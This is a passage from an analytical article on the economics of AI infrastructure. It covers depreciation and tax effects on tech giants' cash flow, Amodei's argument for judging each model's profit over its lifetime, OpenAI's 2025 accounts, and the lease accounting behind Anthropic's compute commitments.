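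Construction in progress lengthens the lag. With a one-year delay, the company in the example would deduct only $6 billion in year 3, less than a sixth of what it spent. Part of this is fair, because machines that are not yet running bring in no revenue. But the company has already committed the money, and it will have to record the charges whether or not it finds customers.

In *Mind The GAAP Again*, the blogger dshr (2026) quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast, reported by the journalist Bryce Elder, that depreciation at Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet will total more than $680 billion over four years. Alphabet's charge could quadruple by the end of 2028, and Oracle's could grow from $4 billion in 2025 to $56 billion in 2029, or 28 percent of the revenue analysts expected. The bank assumed that GPUs last up to six years and data-centre buildings 15 years. The forecast may well be too low,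 because it dates from early 2026 and Meta has since raised its planned spending for that year from $115–135 billion to $135–145 billion.

This argument does not depend on companies having chosen the wrong useful life for their assets. The investor Michael Burry raises that separate question when he estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

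### Tax deductions and operating cash flow

Free cash flow avoids the depreciation lag, but heavy spending on equipment can also make it look better by reducing a company's tax bill. American companies keep one depreciation schedule for their shareholders and another for the tax authorities. A law enacted on July 4, 2025 allows faster tax depreciation on eligible capital expenditure and lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately. Alphabet (2025) noted in its third-quarter results that its operating cash flow included the law's effects, but did not quantify them in that passage.

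Suppose a company with large taxable profits buys $40 billion of equipment and can deduct the whole price at once. At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, the deduction saves it $8.4 billion in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $1.7 billion a year. The total saving is the same, but immediate deduction raises operating cash flow by $6.7 billion in the first year and lowers it by $1.7 billion in each of the next four.

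A company that keeps increasing its spending can put off the reversal by making ever larger deductions, so its cash flow looks best when spending grows fastest. In the seven-year example, deducting every purchase immediately would cut the company's year 3 tax payments by about $5.5 billion, compared with tax based on the depreciation in its published accounts. The benefit then shrinks each year and is gone by year 7, when tax deductions and depreciation are both $40 billion.

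The deduction does not affect operating income, which companies calculate before tax. It has little effect on net income, because companies record the postponed tax as an expense before they pay it. A company without taxable profits gets no immediate benefit. For highly profitable companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, the law has raised recent free cash flow.

### What the four largest spenders reported

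Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all reported large operating profits for the third quarter of 2026, but only Microsoft had positive free cash flow. The operating income in the table comes from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release, the third-quarter releases of Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026), and Rijo's report on Alphabet. The cash figures were compiled by the Chinese broker CSC Financial and appear in 智通财经's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). Operating cash flow for Microsoft and Amazon is the sum of the broker's other two figures. Rounding causes small differences in the totals.

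| $ billion, third quarter of 2026 | Operating income | Operating cash flow | Cash capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 45.9 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
| Alphabet | 40.6 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | 28.1 | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Meta | 13.0 | 32.8 | 33.9 | −1.2 |
| Total | 127.6 | 175.5 | 200.5 | −25.0 |

According to the broker, the four companies' combined capital expenditure rose by 108 percent in a year, while their operating cash flow rose by 10.4 percent. They spent about $104 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025 and generated about $17 billion more in operating cash flow. The same calculation for a year earlier gives a positive free cash flow of about $63 billion.

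The broker's sums are correct, and its figures match what the companies published. Amazon's figure is the hardest to check because the headline cash flows in its releases cover the past 12 months. Its 12-month free cash flow fell by $34.8 billion, from minus $7.6 billion in June (Amazon, 2026, second-quarter release) to minus $42.4 billion in September. Over the same three months, 12-month operating cash flow rose by $6.9 billion, so 12-month capital expenditure must have risen by about $41.7 billion. Because the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025 in the 12-month total, that rise is the difference between the two quarters. Capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025 was $34.2 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). Adding the rise gives $75.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, the same as the broker's figure.

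*Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Meta's own figure for its free cash flow is lower, at minus $2.1 billion. Meta also deducts repayments on finance leases, which its accounts treat as purchases on credit. The broker left those repayments out, and including them would lower the combined figure to about minus $26 billion.

The 108 percent growth rate is more doubtful, mainly because of Microsoft. The broker puts the rise in Microsoft's cash spending on equipment at 103 percent. But Microsoft's preferred measure, which includes equipment obtained through finance leases, rose by only 30 percent, to $45.2 billion, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Microsoft attributed the difference to the gap between receiving equipment and paying for it, and to a smaller share of finance leases. Using Microsoft's broader figure for both years would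 cut the combined growth rate to about 85 percent, so roughly a fifth of the growth in the broker's tally came from how and when Microsoft paid for its equipment.

Operating cash flow also changes for reasons that have little to do with whether AI is profitable. Alphabet's fell by 13 percent from a year earlier, although its operating income rose by 30 percent. Rijo traces much of this to changes in assets and liabilities, including a $3.2 billion increase in inventory during the quarter. Alphabet has begun to sell complete systems built around its TPU chips, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Buying TPUs for sale reduces its operating cash flow, while buying the same chips for its own data centres counts as capital expenditure. Free cash flow falls by the same amount in either case, but operating cash flow and capital expenditure can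 each mislead when taken alone.

To cover its shortfall, Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter, and bought back no shares. Microsoft, by contrast, paid its shareholders $10.2 billion in dividends and share repurchases.

Alphabet also has much more depreciation to come. It spent 6.1 times as much on property and equipment as it charged in depreciation, compared with 4.6 times for CoreWeave in the second quarter. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres, according to 智通财经. If its total spending had the same split and stayed at $51.4 billion a quarter, and the equipment lasted as long as Morgan Stanley assumed, depreciation after six years would be about $41 billion a quarter, nearly five times the present charge. Operating income would fall from $40.6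 billion to about $8 billion if nothing else changed.

Alphabet plans to increase its spending. Its forecast for 2026 implies spending of between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter alone, and it expects a significant increase in 2027.

### The reply that most of the spending is for growth

The companies answer that they are buying equipment for new business, and that customers have already signed contracts for much of it. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy told investors Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "Customers are gobbling it up". Third-quarter revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, grew 39 percent to $46 billion, and its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Jassy expects revenue to grow about 40 percent in each of the next two years.

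Customers had signed long-term contracts worth $578 billion with AWS by the end of September, up from $496 billion three months earlier. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future revenue from business customers and expected to record about 30 percent of it within a year. According to 智通财经, Microsoft said demand still exceeded its supply. Because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity, Microsoft moved the deliveries to the following half-year and lowered its 2026 capital expenditure forecast from about $175 billion to about $170 billion.

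These figures are strong evidence that the cloud companies' spending increases their sales rather than only maintaining them. Amazon's capital expenditure was about $211 billion over the 12 months to September. AWS's annualized revenue rose by about $52 billion over the same period, or roughly 25 cents for every dollar Amazon spent. In the cluster example, a dollar of equipment brings in 30 cents of rent a year. Amazon's figure is close to that even though its spending also covers warehouses, robots, satellites and equipment that is not yet running, which suggests that most of the computing equipment added to sales. The comparison is rough because AWS revenue can also grow through higher prices and through services that need few accelerators.

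The contracts are weaker evidence about the years after that. Those at AWS have an average of 6.1 years left, weighted by value. If accelerators last five years, Amazon may have to replace some of them to deliver what it has already sold, and the replacements would be maintenance capex. Some of the customers are AI developers or companies building their own models, such as OpenAI and Meta, which both signed new AWS agreements during the quarter. Spending that counts as growth for Amazon may be what one of these customers needs to keep up with its rivals.

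Meta can't make the same argument, because it doesn't rent its accelerators to outsiders and so has no comparable contracts. Its return has to come from its own products, mainly advertising. Meta's revenue rose by 26 percent, helped by a 14 percent increase in the average price of an advertisement, while its cash capital expenditure rose by 80 percent. Operating income rose by only about 11 percent, even excluding the $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement. Some of the spending is for products that have only just started, including the Muse agent, so it is too early to say that the money was badly spent. But the case for calling it growth spending depends much more on the company's own forecasts than it does at Amazon or Microsoft.

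Jassy also gave investors a reason that fits Buffett's definition of maintenance capex, which covers spending to keep a competitive position. After describing the chance to turn AWS into a business with a trillion dollars of yearly revenue, he said that Amazon has to invest if it wants to remain the leader, according to 鲍. The same data centre can serve both growth and maintenance, and Jassy did not say how much of the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend in 2026 it would need just to keep its present customers.

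### Why outsiders cannot separate growth from maintenance

A company that replaces 1,000 old accelerators with 1,000 new ones, each three times as fast, triples its computing power. An analyst who counts machines would call the whole purchase maintenance, while one who counts computing power would call a third of it maintenance and the rest growth. If every rival has made the same upgrade and prices have fallen by two thirds, the company's revenue has not changed, and the whole purchase could again be called maintenance. To choose between these answers, an analyst needs to know what sales would have been without the new machines, which even the company's managers can only estimate.

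Outsiders lack the figures to estimate how much capital expenditure is maintenance. Rajgopal notes that companies do not disclose what it would cost to replace their present computing capability. New chips may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling, so some spending on buildings may also be maintenance, even when the old building is still sound.

Microsoft publishes the share of its capital expenditure that goes on short-lived assets such as processors and GPUs. The share was about 75 percent in the latest quarter, up from about two thirds in the previous three quarters and about 50 percent a year earlier, according to 财联社. The news agency interprets the increase as a sign that Microsoft is favouring equipment that brings in revenue quickly. The increase also means that Microsoft will have to replace a larger part of this year's purchases within a few years. But the share does not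 show how many of the new GPUs replaced old ones.

Even with perfect information, the split between growth and replacement would change over time. In the seven-year example, no machine reaches the end of its life before the end of year 5, so in physical terms all spending up to then is growth. In year 6 the company has to replace the $10 billion of equipment it bought in year 1, which takes a quarter of that year's spending. Replacements take half in year 7 and the whole $40 billion in year 8, if equipment prices haven't changed. Because the large AI clusters are so new, the companies can truthfully say that little of their present spending replaces worn-out accelerators, but this won't remain true for long unless spending keeps growing.

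Almost any verdict on Alphabet's business is possible, depending on how much of its capital expenditure is counted as maintenance. The table starts from operating income before depreciation, $48.9 billion, and deducts different shares of third-quarter capital expenditure as maintenance, in place of depreciation. Buffett's own measure starts from net profit, but the table uses operating income because Alphabet's net profit includes large gains and losses on shares in other companies.

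| Share of capital expenditure that is maintenance | Maintenance capex ($ billion) | Operating income after maintenance capex ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (equal to depreciation) | 8.4 | 40.6 |
| 25% | 12.8 | 36.1 |
| 50% | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 38.5 | 10.4 |
| 100% | 51.4 | −2.4 |

Alphabet would make a profit on this measure unless maintenance took more than 95 percent of its capital expenditure. The threshold is that high because search and advertising bring in so much money, so it is little evidence of whether Alphabet's AI equipment pays for itself.

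CoreWeave has no such business. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned about $1.34 billion after stock pay but before depreciation and amortisation, and it spent $6.42 billion on property and equipment. It would have made a loss on this measure if more than 21 percent of that spending had gone to maintenance, or more than 11 percent once interest is deducted. CoreWeave's fleet is young and its sales have been growing very fast, so the share spent on maintenance may be below those limits for now.

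Anthropic's suppliers buy most of the machines it uses, so its positive free cash flow does not prove the sceptics wrong. If those suppliers have to replace their accelerators sooner than planned, or with more expensive ones, they will try to recover the cost when Anthropic's contracts come up for renewal.

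## The case for judging each model over its lifetime

Operating income and free cash flow measure a company over a quarter or a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for judging each model over its lifetime instead. A developer pays to train a model, sells access to it for a while and then replaces it. In his view, every model can repay its training cost even while the company reports larger losses each year.

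Amodei made the argument in a podcast interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5 billion. The episode page, Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, lists the passage as "AI models as standalone P&Ls", or profit-and-loss accounts. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example. A developer trains a model for $100 million in 2023. In 2024 the model brings in $200 million, and the developer spends $1 billion on a successor. If the pattern continues, the successor brings in $2 billion in 2025, and the developer spends $10 billion on a third model.

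Each finished model has earned twice what it cost. But the company lost $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third, because each year it deducted the cost of the next model from the revenue of the previous one.

The company's profit would look very different if it capitalised training, which means treating the cost as an asset, as it would with equipment. The table extends the example by two years, with training spending kept at $10 billion. The charges to profit start the year after training, when the model goes on sale.

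| $ million | Revenue | Training spending | Profit if charged at once | Profit if spread over one year | Profit if spread over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 | 100 | 150 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| 2026 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,500 |
| 2027 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

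All three methods give the same result once spending has been flat for long enough. Until then, spreading each model's cost over two years overstates profit. Each model in the example sells for only one year, yet at the end of 2026 the company would still carry half the cost of its 2025 model as an asset. The estimate of a model's life matters as much as the estimate of a chip's life does for a company that owns its machines.

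If a model earns *k* dollars, after the cost of serving customers, for each dollar spent on training it, then it repays its training cost when *k* is greater than 1. But if training spending grows by a factor of *g* each year, the company receives only *k*/*g* dollars from the previous model for each dollar it spends on training this year, so it makes a profit only when *k* is greater than *g*. In Amodei's example, *k* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the company loses 80 cents for each dollar it spends on training. Rising losses are therefore compatible both with models that repay their cost, when *k* is between 1 and *g*, and with models that never do, when *k* is below 1.

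The calculations above leave out the cost of serving customers. With a gross margin of 50 percent, the first model's $200 million of revenue would leave $100 million, just enough to repay its training, and *k* would be 1. The example also assumes that revenue grows as fast as training costs. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year at first. In remarks that The Singju Post transcribed in mid-2025, Amodei said revenue had gone from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to well above $4 billion so far that year. If training costs grow tenfold and revenue only fourfold, the second model in the example costs $1 billion and brings in $800 million.

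### Why companies charge training to profit at once

American accounting rules have no special treatment for AI models. According to KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026), a model that customers can reach only over the internet counts as internal-use software, even though the developer sells access to it. The developer capitalises the direct costs of building it once managers have committed the money and completion is probable. It must expense indirect costs, including rented compute and server depreciation not dedicated to the project. Many companies that sell access to their software report the expensed costs as research and development (R&D).

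A developer that moves its machines between training, experiments and serving customers will find it hard to show that the machines were dedicated to one model. But the accounting rules do not forbid capitalising training costs. Kruger (2026), in *Accounting for AI Development Costs Under US GAAP*, compares training to writing code and concludes that its cost should be capitalised during a project's development phase. Kruger also expects AI projects to incur an unusually large share of their costs before that phase, when companies must expense them.

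The rules differ for software that customers can take away and run themselves. A company expenses the development costs until it establishes that the product is technologically feasible. Deloitte notes that companies often reach this point shortly before release, so many capitalise very little.

An amended rule, ASU 2025-06, replaces the project stages for internal-use software with a test of whether "significant development uncertainty" remains, according to EY's *A closer look at the FASB's amended guidance* (2025). Companies must apply it in financial years starting after December 15, 2027, but may adopt it earlier. Kruger writes that under the new test, a company must resolve uncertainty about novel or unproven features through coding and testing before it capitalises anything. Developers use frontier training runs to get abilities that earlier models lacked, so the uncertainty will probably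 last until a run is nearly over. A company that repeats a proven training method has a better case for capitalising its costs, and could report a higher profit than a frontier developer that spends the same amount on training.

The machines, by contrast, are capitalised. Suppose a developer owns the $10 billion cluster from the earlier example and uses it for three months to train a model. It charges $0.5 billion of depreciation and $0.1 billion of power and upkeep to R&D. At the end of the quarter, its balance sheet shows $9.5 billion of machines and nothing for the model. If it had licensed training data that it could also use for other projects, it would capitalise the data too. The difference is reasonable, since the developer can reuse chips and data if the model fails, while the failed model is worth almost nothing. But a successful model also appears as a pure loss until customers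 start paying for it.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

The best public test of Amodei's argument outside his own company comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Ed Zitron, 2026) reports figures from the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Of which owed to Microsoft, 2025 |
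|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

OpenAI's revenue beat its target of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). After the cost of revenue, OpenAI had $5.57 billion left, a gross margin of about 43 percent, up from 28 percent in 2024. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion of R&D charges from Microsoft are most likely the cost of training models. The charges probably also include experiments that never led to a product.

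OpenAI's net loss was $60.35 billion but, as at Anthropic, most of it ($41.55 billion) came from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) suggests that the loss without these changes was closer to $8 billion, but subtracting them from the net loss gives $18.8 billion, which is much nearer the operating loss.

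Amodei's method would match 2024 R&D with 2025 sales. Charging 2024's $7.81 billion instead of 2025's $19.18 billion cuts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss to about $9.5 billion. If OpenAI spread each year's R&D over the following two years, the 2025 charge would be half of 2024's R&D plus half of 2023's. The loss would then be between $5.6 billion and $9.5 billion, as long as R&D was lower in 2023 than in 2024. With no R&D charge at all, OpenAI would still have lost $1.7 billion.

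So the accounting explains more than half of OpenAI's reported loss, but correcting for it still leaves a loss. Gross profit in 2025 covered only 71 percent of the previous year's R&D, which makes *k* about 0.7. This estimate may be too low, because some work from 2024 will help sell models in 2026 and later. It may also be too high, because OpenAI earned part of its 2025 revenue from models it developed that year, and the calculation leaves out their cost.

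A similar calculation for 2026 depends heavily on serving costs. At a gross margin of 43 percent, OpenAI would need about $45 billion of revenue to cover its 2025 R&D. Sacra reports revenue of $12.4 billion for the first half and an annualized rate of $40 billion in July, so second-half sales would have to be more than 60 percent above July's pace. Sacra also cites a projection that inference will cost $14.1 billion in 2026. If that figure includes the entire cost of revenue, OpenAI would need only about $33 billion, and second-half sales at July's pace would bring its revenue for the year very close to that.

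### The cost of serving free users

The 43 percent margin is less certain than it looks, because the published figures do not show where OpenAI books the compute for free users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million subscribers, according to TechSpot. A company could count free users' compute as a cost of revenue, or as marketing because the free service attracts subscribers.

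Analysts disagree about where OpenAI records the cost of free users' compute. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates this cost at about $2.9 billion and treats it as part of the cost of revenue behind a reported 33 percent gross margin. The research institute Epoch AI puts it at about $4 billion. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) suggests that OpenAI counted it under sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, citing a jump in reported spending on that line.

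The audited figures give some support to each side. Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of compute but accounts for only $0.53 billion of sales and marketing, so that category can include most of the free users' compute only if other suppliers provided it. But the cost of revenue looks too small to cover everything. Sevilla and colleagues cite press reports that paying users needed about $4.5 billion of inference in 2025, and that OpenAI pays Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, or $2.6 billion. If the cost of revenue includes both, they account for $7.1 billion of the $7.5 billion.

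If the cost of revenue includes PitchBook's $2.9 billion figure for free users, the margin without them is about 65 percent. If the cost of revenue excludes another $4 billion, the margin across all users is 12 percent. Anyone calculating how quickly a model repays its cost has to choose a margin from that range, and the choice changes the result several-fold.

### Whether GPT-5 repaid its development

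Sevilla and colleagues tried to apply Amodei's test to a single generation of models. They had no cost or revenue figures for GPT-5 alone, so they counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They put revenue at about $6 billion and inference costs at a little over $4 billion, which left roughly $2 billion of gross profit. They compared this with R&D spending between the releases of an earlier model, o3, in April and GPT-5 in August, which they estimated at $5 billion. On these figures, GPT-5 recovered about 40 percent of its development cost.

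The authors published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March, before the audited accounts became public. Those accounts have replaced several of the inputs:

| OpenAI, full year 2025 | Estimate before the accounts | Audited figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Research and development | $15 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Gross margin | 33% | 43% |

On the revised figures, GPT-5 still did not recover its R&D cost during its four months as the flagship. Sevilla and colleagues assign 35 percent of the year's R&D to the months before GPT-5, which now comes to about $6.7 billion. At the audited margin for the year, gross profit during the four months was about $2.6 billion, still close to 40 percent of that cost. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about eleven months as the flagship to recover it.

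Two choices in the study matter more than the corrected inputs. The first is the use of gross profit, which excludes marketing, administration and salaries outside R&D. The authors defend it by arguing that marketing normally grows more slowly than revenue, but at OpenAI in 2025 revenue rose 3.5 times while sales and marketing costs rose more than five times. If that increase reflects free users' compute or a temporary push for business customers, gross profit may still be the better guide to later years. On the audited figures for 2025, though, OpenAI had nothing left for R&D after its other costs.

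The second choice is where one model ends and the next begins. GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1 in December 2025, and the analysis treats it as a new model because it had a more recent knowledge cutoff and, reportedly, a new architecture. Counting the whole family up to early 2026 instead raises gross profit to around $4 billion and development costs to over $7 billion. The analysis suggests that three more months of sales might have closed the gap. Including the cost of earlier reasoning models, which probably helped OpenAI develop GPT-5, could widen it again.

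Epoch AI has also broken down the 2025 spending of three other developers. Its figures for Anthropic, which it calls somewhat speculative, come from press reports of Anthropic's projections. Its figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published for their January 2026 share sales.

| Share of total costs | R&D compute | Inference compute | Staff and other |
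|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 38% |

All three spent more on developing models than on running them. Z.ai spent about $20 on R&D compute for each dollar of inference, so its results depend almost entirely on whether that work brings in revenue later. Anthropic's R&D has already brought in revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, the company's revenue exceeded its entire compute bill, including new training, by about $14.4 billion. That is 3.5 times the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates it spent on R&D compute in 2025. These figures support Amodei's view much more strongly than his example does, although they come from one company in a year of exceptional growth.

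### What happens when growth slows

Supporters of the lifetime view expect profits to appear once training budgets stop multiplying. A contributor to *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes a company with a gross margin of 50 percent. It can use half its compute to serve customers and use the revenue to pay for the other half, which goes to R&D. If the company needs three times as much compute next year, it will use 1.5 times its present total to serve customers. Using that much compute for R&D this year would require more than the company has, even if it stopped serving customers. On this account, growth causes the losses, and they would end when the growth stops.

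OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 would have paid for only 29 percent of that year's R&D, so the company would have to do more than stop growing to cover that spending. It would need a much higher margin, much more revenue from the same research, or a large cut in research.

Cutting training spending is risky for any company that does it alone. Dubach points out that if leading models stop improving, open-source models can catch up and offer the same abilities at much lower cost. The developer would save on training but lose the revenue that was supposed to cover the cost of its earlier models. The forum argument is stronger if all the main developers slow down together, or if customers stay for reasons other than having the best model.

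A developer whose models each make a profit over their lifetimes could still fail if investors stopped funding it before the revenue arrived. Sevilla and colleagues compare AI developers with Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 alone was almost two thirds of that. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, the company ended the year with about $25 billion in cash, enough to cover roughly one more year of losses at the same rate, and then raised $122 billion in March 2026. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI projects a total of $278 billion in negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030.

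### How long a model keeps earning

Amodei's example gives each model a year of sales, but Sevilla and colleagues say that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. The investor newsletter Clouded Judgement's *In Defense of Model Lab Profitability* (2026) is more optimistic about margins, but it also treats the time needed to pay back the cost of training as the main question.

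If a developer has to replace its model every few months to keep its customers, training is a recurring cost, much like the maintenance capex that sceptics want to deduct. With GPT-5's figures, a developer that never grew would spend $6.7 billion every four months and earn $2.6 billion of gross profit, so it would lose money on every model. If each model sold for a year at the same monthly rate, the model would earn about $7.4 billion, slightly more than it cost.

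A short model life also removes most of the benefit of capitalising training, because it brings the model's lifetime accounts closer to ordinary accounts. If OpenAI had delayed charging its R&D against profit by four months, to match GPT-5's development and sales periods, its 2025 operating loss would have been about $16 billion, compared with $9.5 billion for a one-year delay.

Quick, cheap training lowers the cost each model has to recover, but it also lets rivals catch up sooner. The investor Tunguz reports that Laguna S 2.1, a model from the developer Poolside, went from kickoff to release in 52 days. Customers may also be slow to find uses for new abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei illustrated this delay with COVID-19 vaccines, which took about a year and a half to reach most people after scientists developed them. If AI spreads through businesses that slowly, much of the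 revenue a model makes possible will go to its successors.

PitchBook reports that 41 percent of OpenAI's subscribers leave within a year, so most stay while the company replaces its flagship model several times. OpenAI's retention among business customers is 88 percent. This supports spreading R&D costs over more than four months, since a subscriber who joined for GPT-5 may still be paying when GPT-5.2 arrives. But the subscriber may be staying because of GPT-5.2. In that case, the revenue belongs to the newer model, and the cost of training that model was part of the cost of keeping the subscriber.

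Data on how older models sell after a rival releases a better one would help to decide between these readings. Developers could publish these figures for business customers who choose a model by name and pay by use. Subscription revenue is harder to divide by model, because one monthly fee covers every model. A model like GPT-5 could repay its development even at OpenAI's 2025 margin if it typically kept most of its sales for a year, but not if its sales collapsed within four or five months.

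Outsiders would also need to know how much of each model's training cost is new spending. A developer can spread the cost of a base model over three releases if it builds all three on that base, but not if it starts from scratch each time. KPMG makes a related distinction for software. Training that gives a model new functions may qualify as an asset, but retraining that only keeps it current is maintenance, which a company expenses. This distinction is harder to apply to a frontier developer, because it may need to add new functions every few months just to keep its existing customers.

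## Where the spending appears when a developer rents its computing power

Suppose a supplier spends one dollar on machines that it will rent to an AI developer. The supplier records the dollar on its balance sheet as construction in progress until the machines start work, then records 20 cents of depreciation a year for five years. To earn 10 percent a year on its money, it has to collect about 26.4 cents from the developer at the end of each year, or $1.32 in total. The developer records these payments as an expense.

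The developer often signs the contract a year or more before the first payment. Until then, its balance sheet shows neither the machines nor a debt, and investors can find the commitment only in the notes to the accounts. Once the machines are running, the effect on its profit depends on the kind of contract.

### The same cluster under three contracts

Under American accounting rules, a contract is a lease if the customer controls particular machines for an agreed time. If the supplier promises only an amount of computing and can use any machines to provide it, the contract is for a service. A lease is a finance lease, in effect a purchase on credit, if it covers most of the machines' life or if the payments are worth nearly the full price of the machines. Companies commonly set these thresholds at 75 percent of the life and 90 percent of the price. Most other leases are operating leases,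 whose cost appears as rent spread evenly over the lease.

Suppose the developer gets the $10 billion cluster for five payments of $2.64 billion, one at the end of each year, earning the owner 10 percent annual interest. Power and upkeep cost the same under every contract, so the table leaves them out.

| First year ($ billion) | Service contract | Operating lease | Finance lease |
|---|---|---|---|
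| EBITDA | −2.64 | −2.64 | 0 |
| Operating income | −2.64 | −2.64 | −2.00 |
| Profit after interest, before tax | −2.64 | −2.64 | −3.00 |
| Free cash flow | −2.64 | −2.64 | −1.00 |
| Lease debt when the machines start work | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With a finance lease, the developer records a $10 billion asset and a $10 billion debt. It amortises a fifth of the asset each year, which reduces operating income by $2 billion but leaves EBITDA unchanged. Interest in the first year is 10 percent of the debt, or $1 billion, and is deducted after operating income. The remaining $1.64 billion of that year's payment repays principal.

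Companies report repayments of principal on a finance lease as financing, like repayments of bank loans, so free cash flow excludes them. Over five years the developer pays $13.2 billion under any of the three contracts. Free cash flow falls by the full amount under a service contract or an operating lease, but only by the $3.2 billion of interest under a finance lease. It omits the other $10 billion, which is the price of the cluster, unless the company voluntarily deducts lease repayments, as Meta does.

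The finance lease also puts more of the cost in the early years. The developer's total charge falls from $3 billion in the first year to $2.24 billion in the fifth, because interest falls as the debt shrinks. Total profit over the five years is the same under all three contracts.

A developer cannot freely choose which column applies. The five payments in the example have a present value of exactly $10 billion at 10 percent interest, so the lease would be a finance lease even if the machines lasted ten years. For the lease to qualify as an operating lease, the payments would have to fall below about $2.37 billion a year, and the machines would have to last more than six and a half years. The owner would then need to recover at least $1.6 billion by selling or re-renting the machines after the lease ended.

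Few lenders want to depend on the resale price of five-year-old accelerators, so someone usually guarantees part of it. The guaranteed amount counts towards the developer's 90 percent threshold only if the developer gives the guarantee, not if an unrelated company such as the chip supplier does. A supplier's guarantee can therefore reassure lenders and also help the developer keep the lease classified as operating.

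### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026, far less than it had committed to spend under contracts. At June 30, it had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments (signed promises to buy goods or services later) and about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Six months earlier, those totals were $54.6 billion and $50.2 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). New and amended agreements after June 30 added about $245 billion of minimum obligations.

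Anthropic's October prospectus left the overall total blank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the total as about $895.4 billion on November 2, counting purchase commitments and leases signed through September 30 and afterward, and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10. Nearly all of it is for computing and related infrastructure.

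Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the timing of the earlier total. The yearly averages below are calculated from its figures.

| Payments due | Total ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about 378 | 116 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 448 | 30 |

The payments due in the first 12 months are 77 percent more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter compute bill. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that they are also slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

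### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic's first filing gave no total, and its separate measures overlapped, so each news outlet added up a different set of contracts. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted deals before the prospectus was public. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gives one total for cloud computing and another that includes leased chips. A tracker described in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts the full stated value of each contract, even when that value is only a maximum.

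| Anthropic's commitments ($ billion) | Source | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| at least 475 | Kahn | Future cloud computing purchases |
| 517 | The Information | Deals reached over 11 months |
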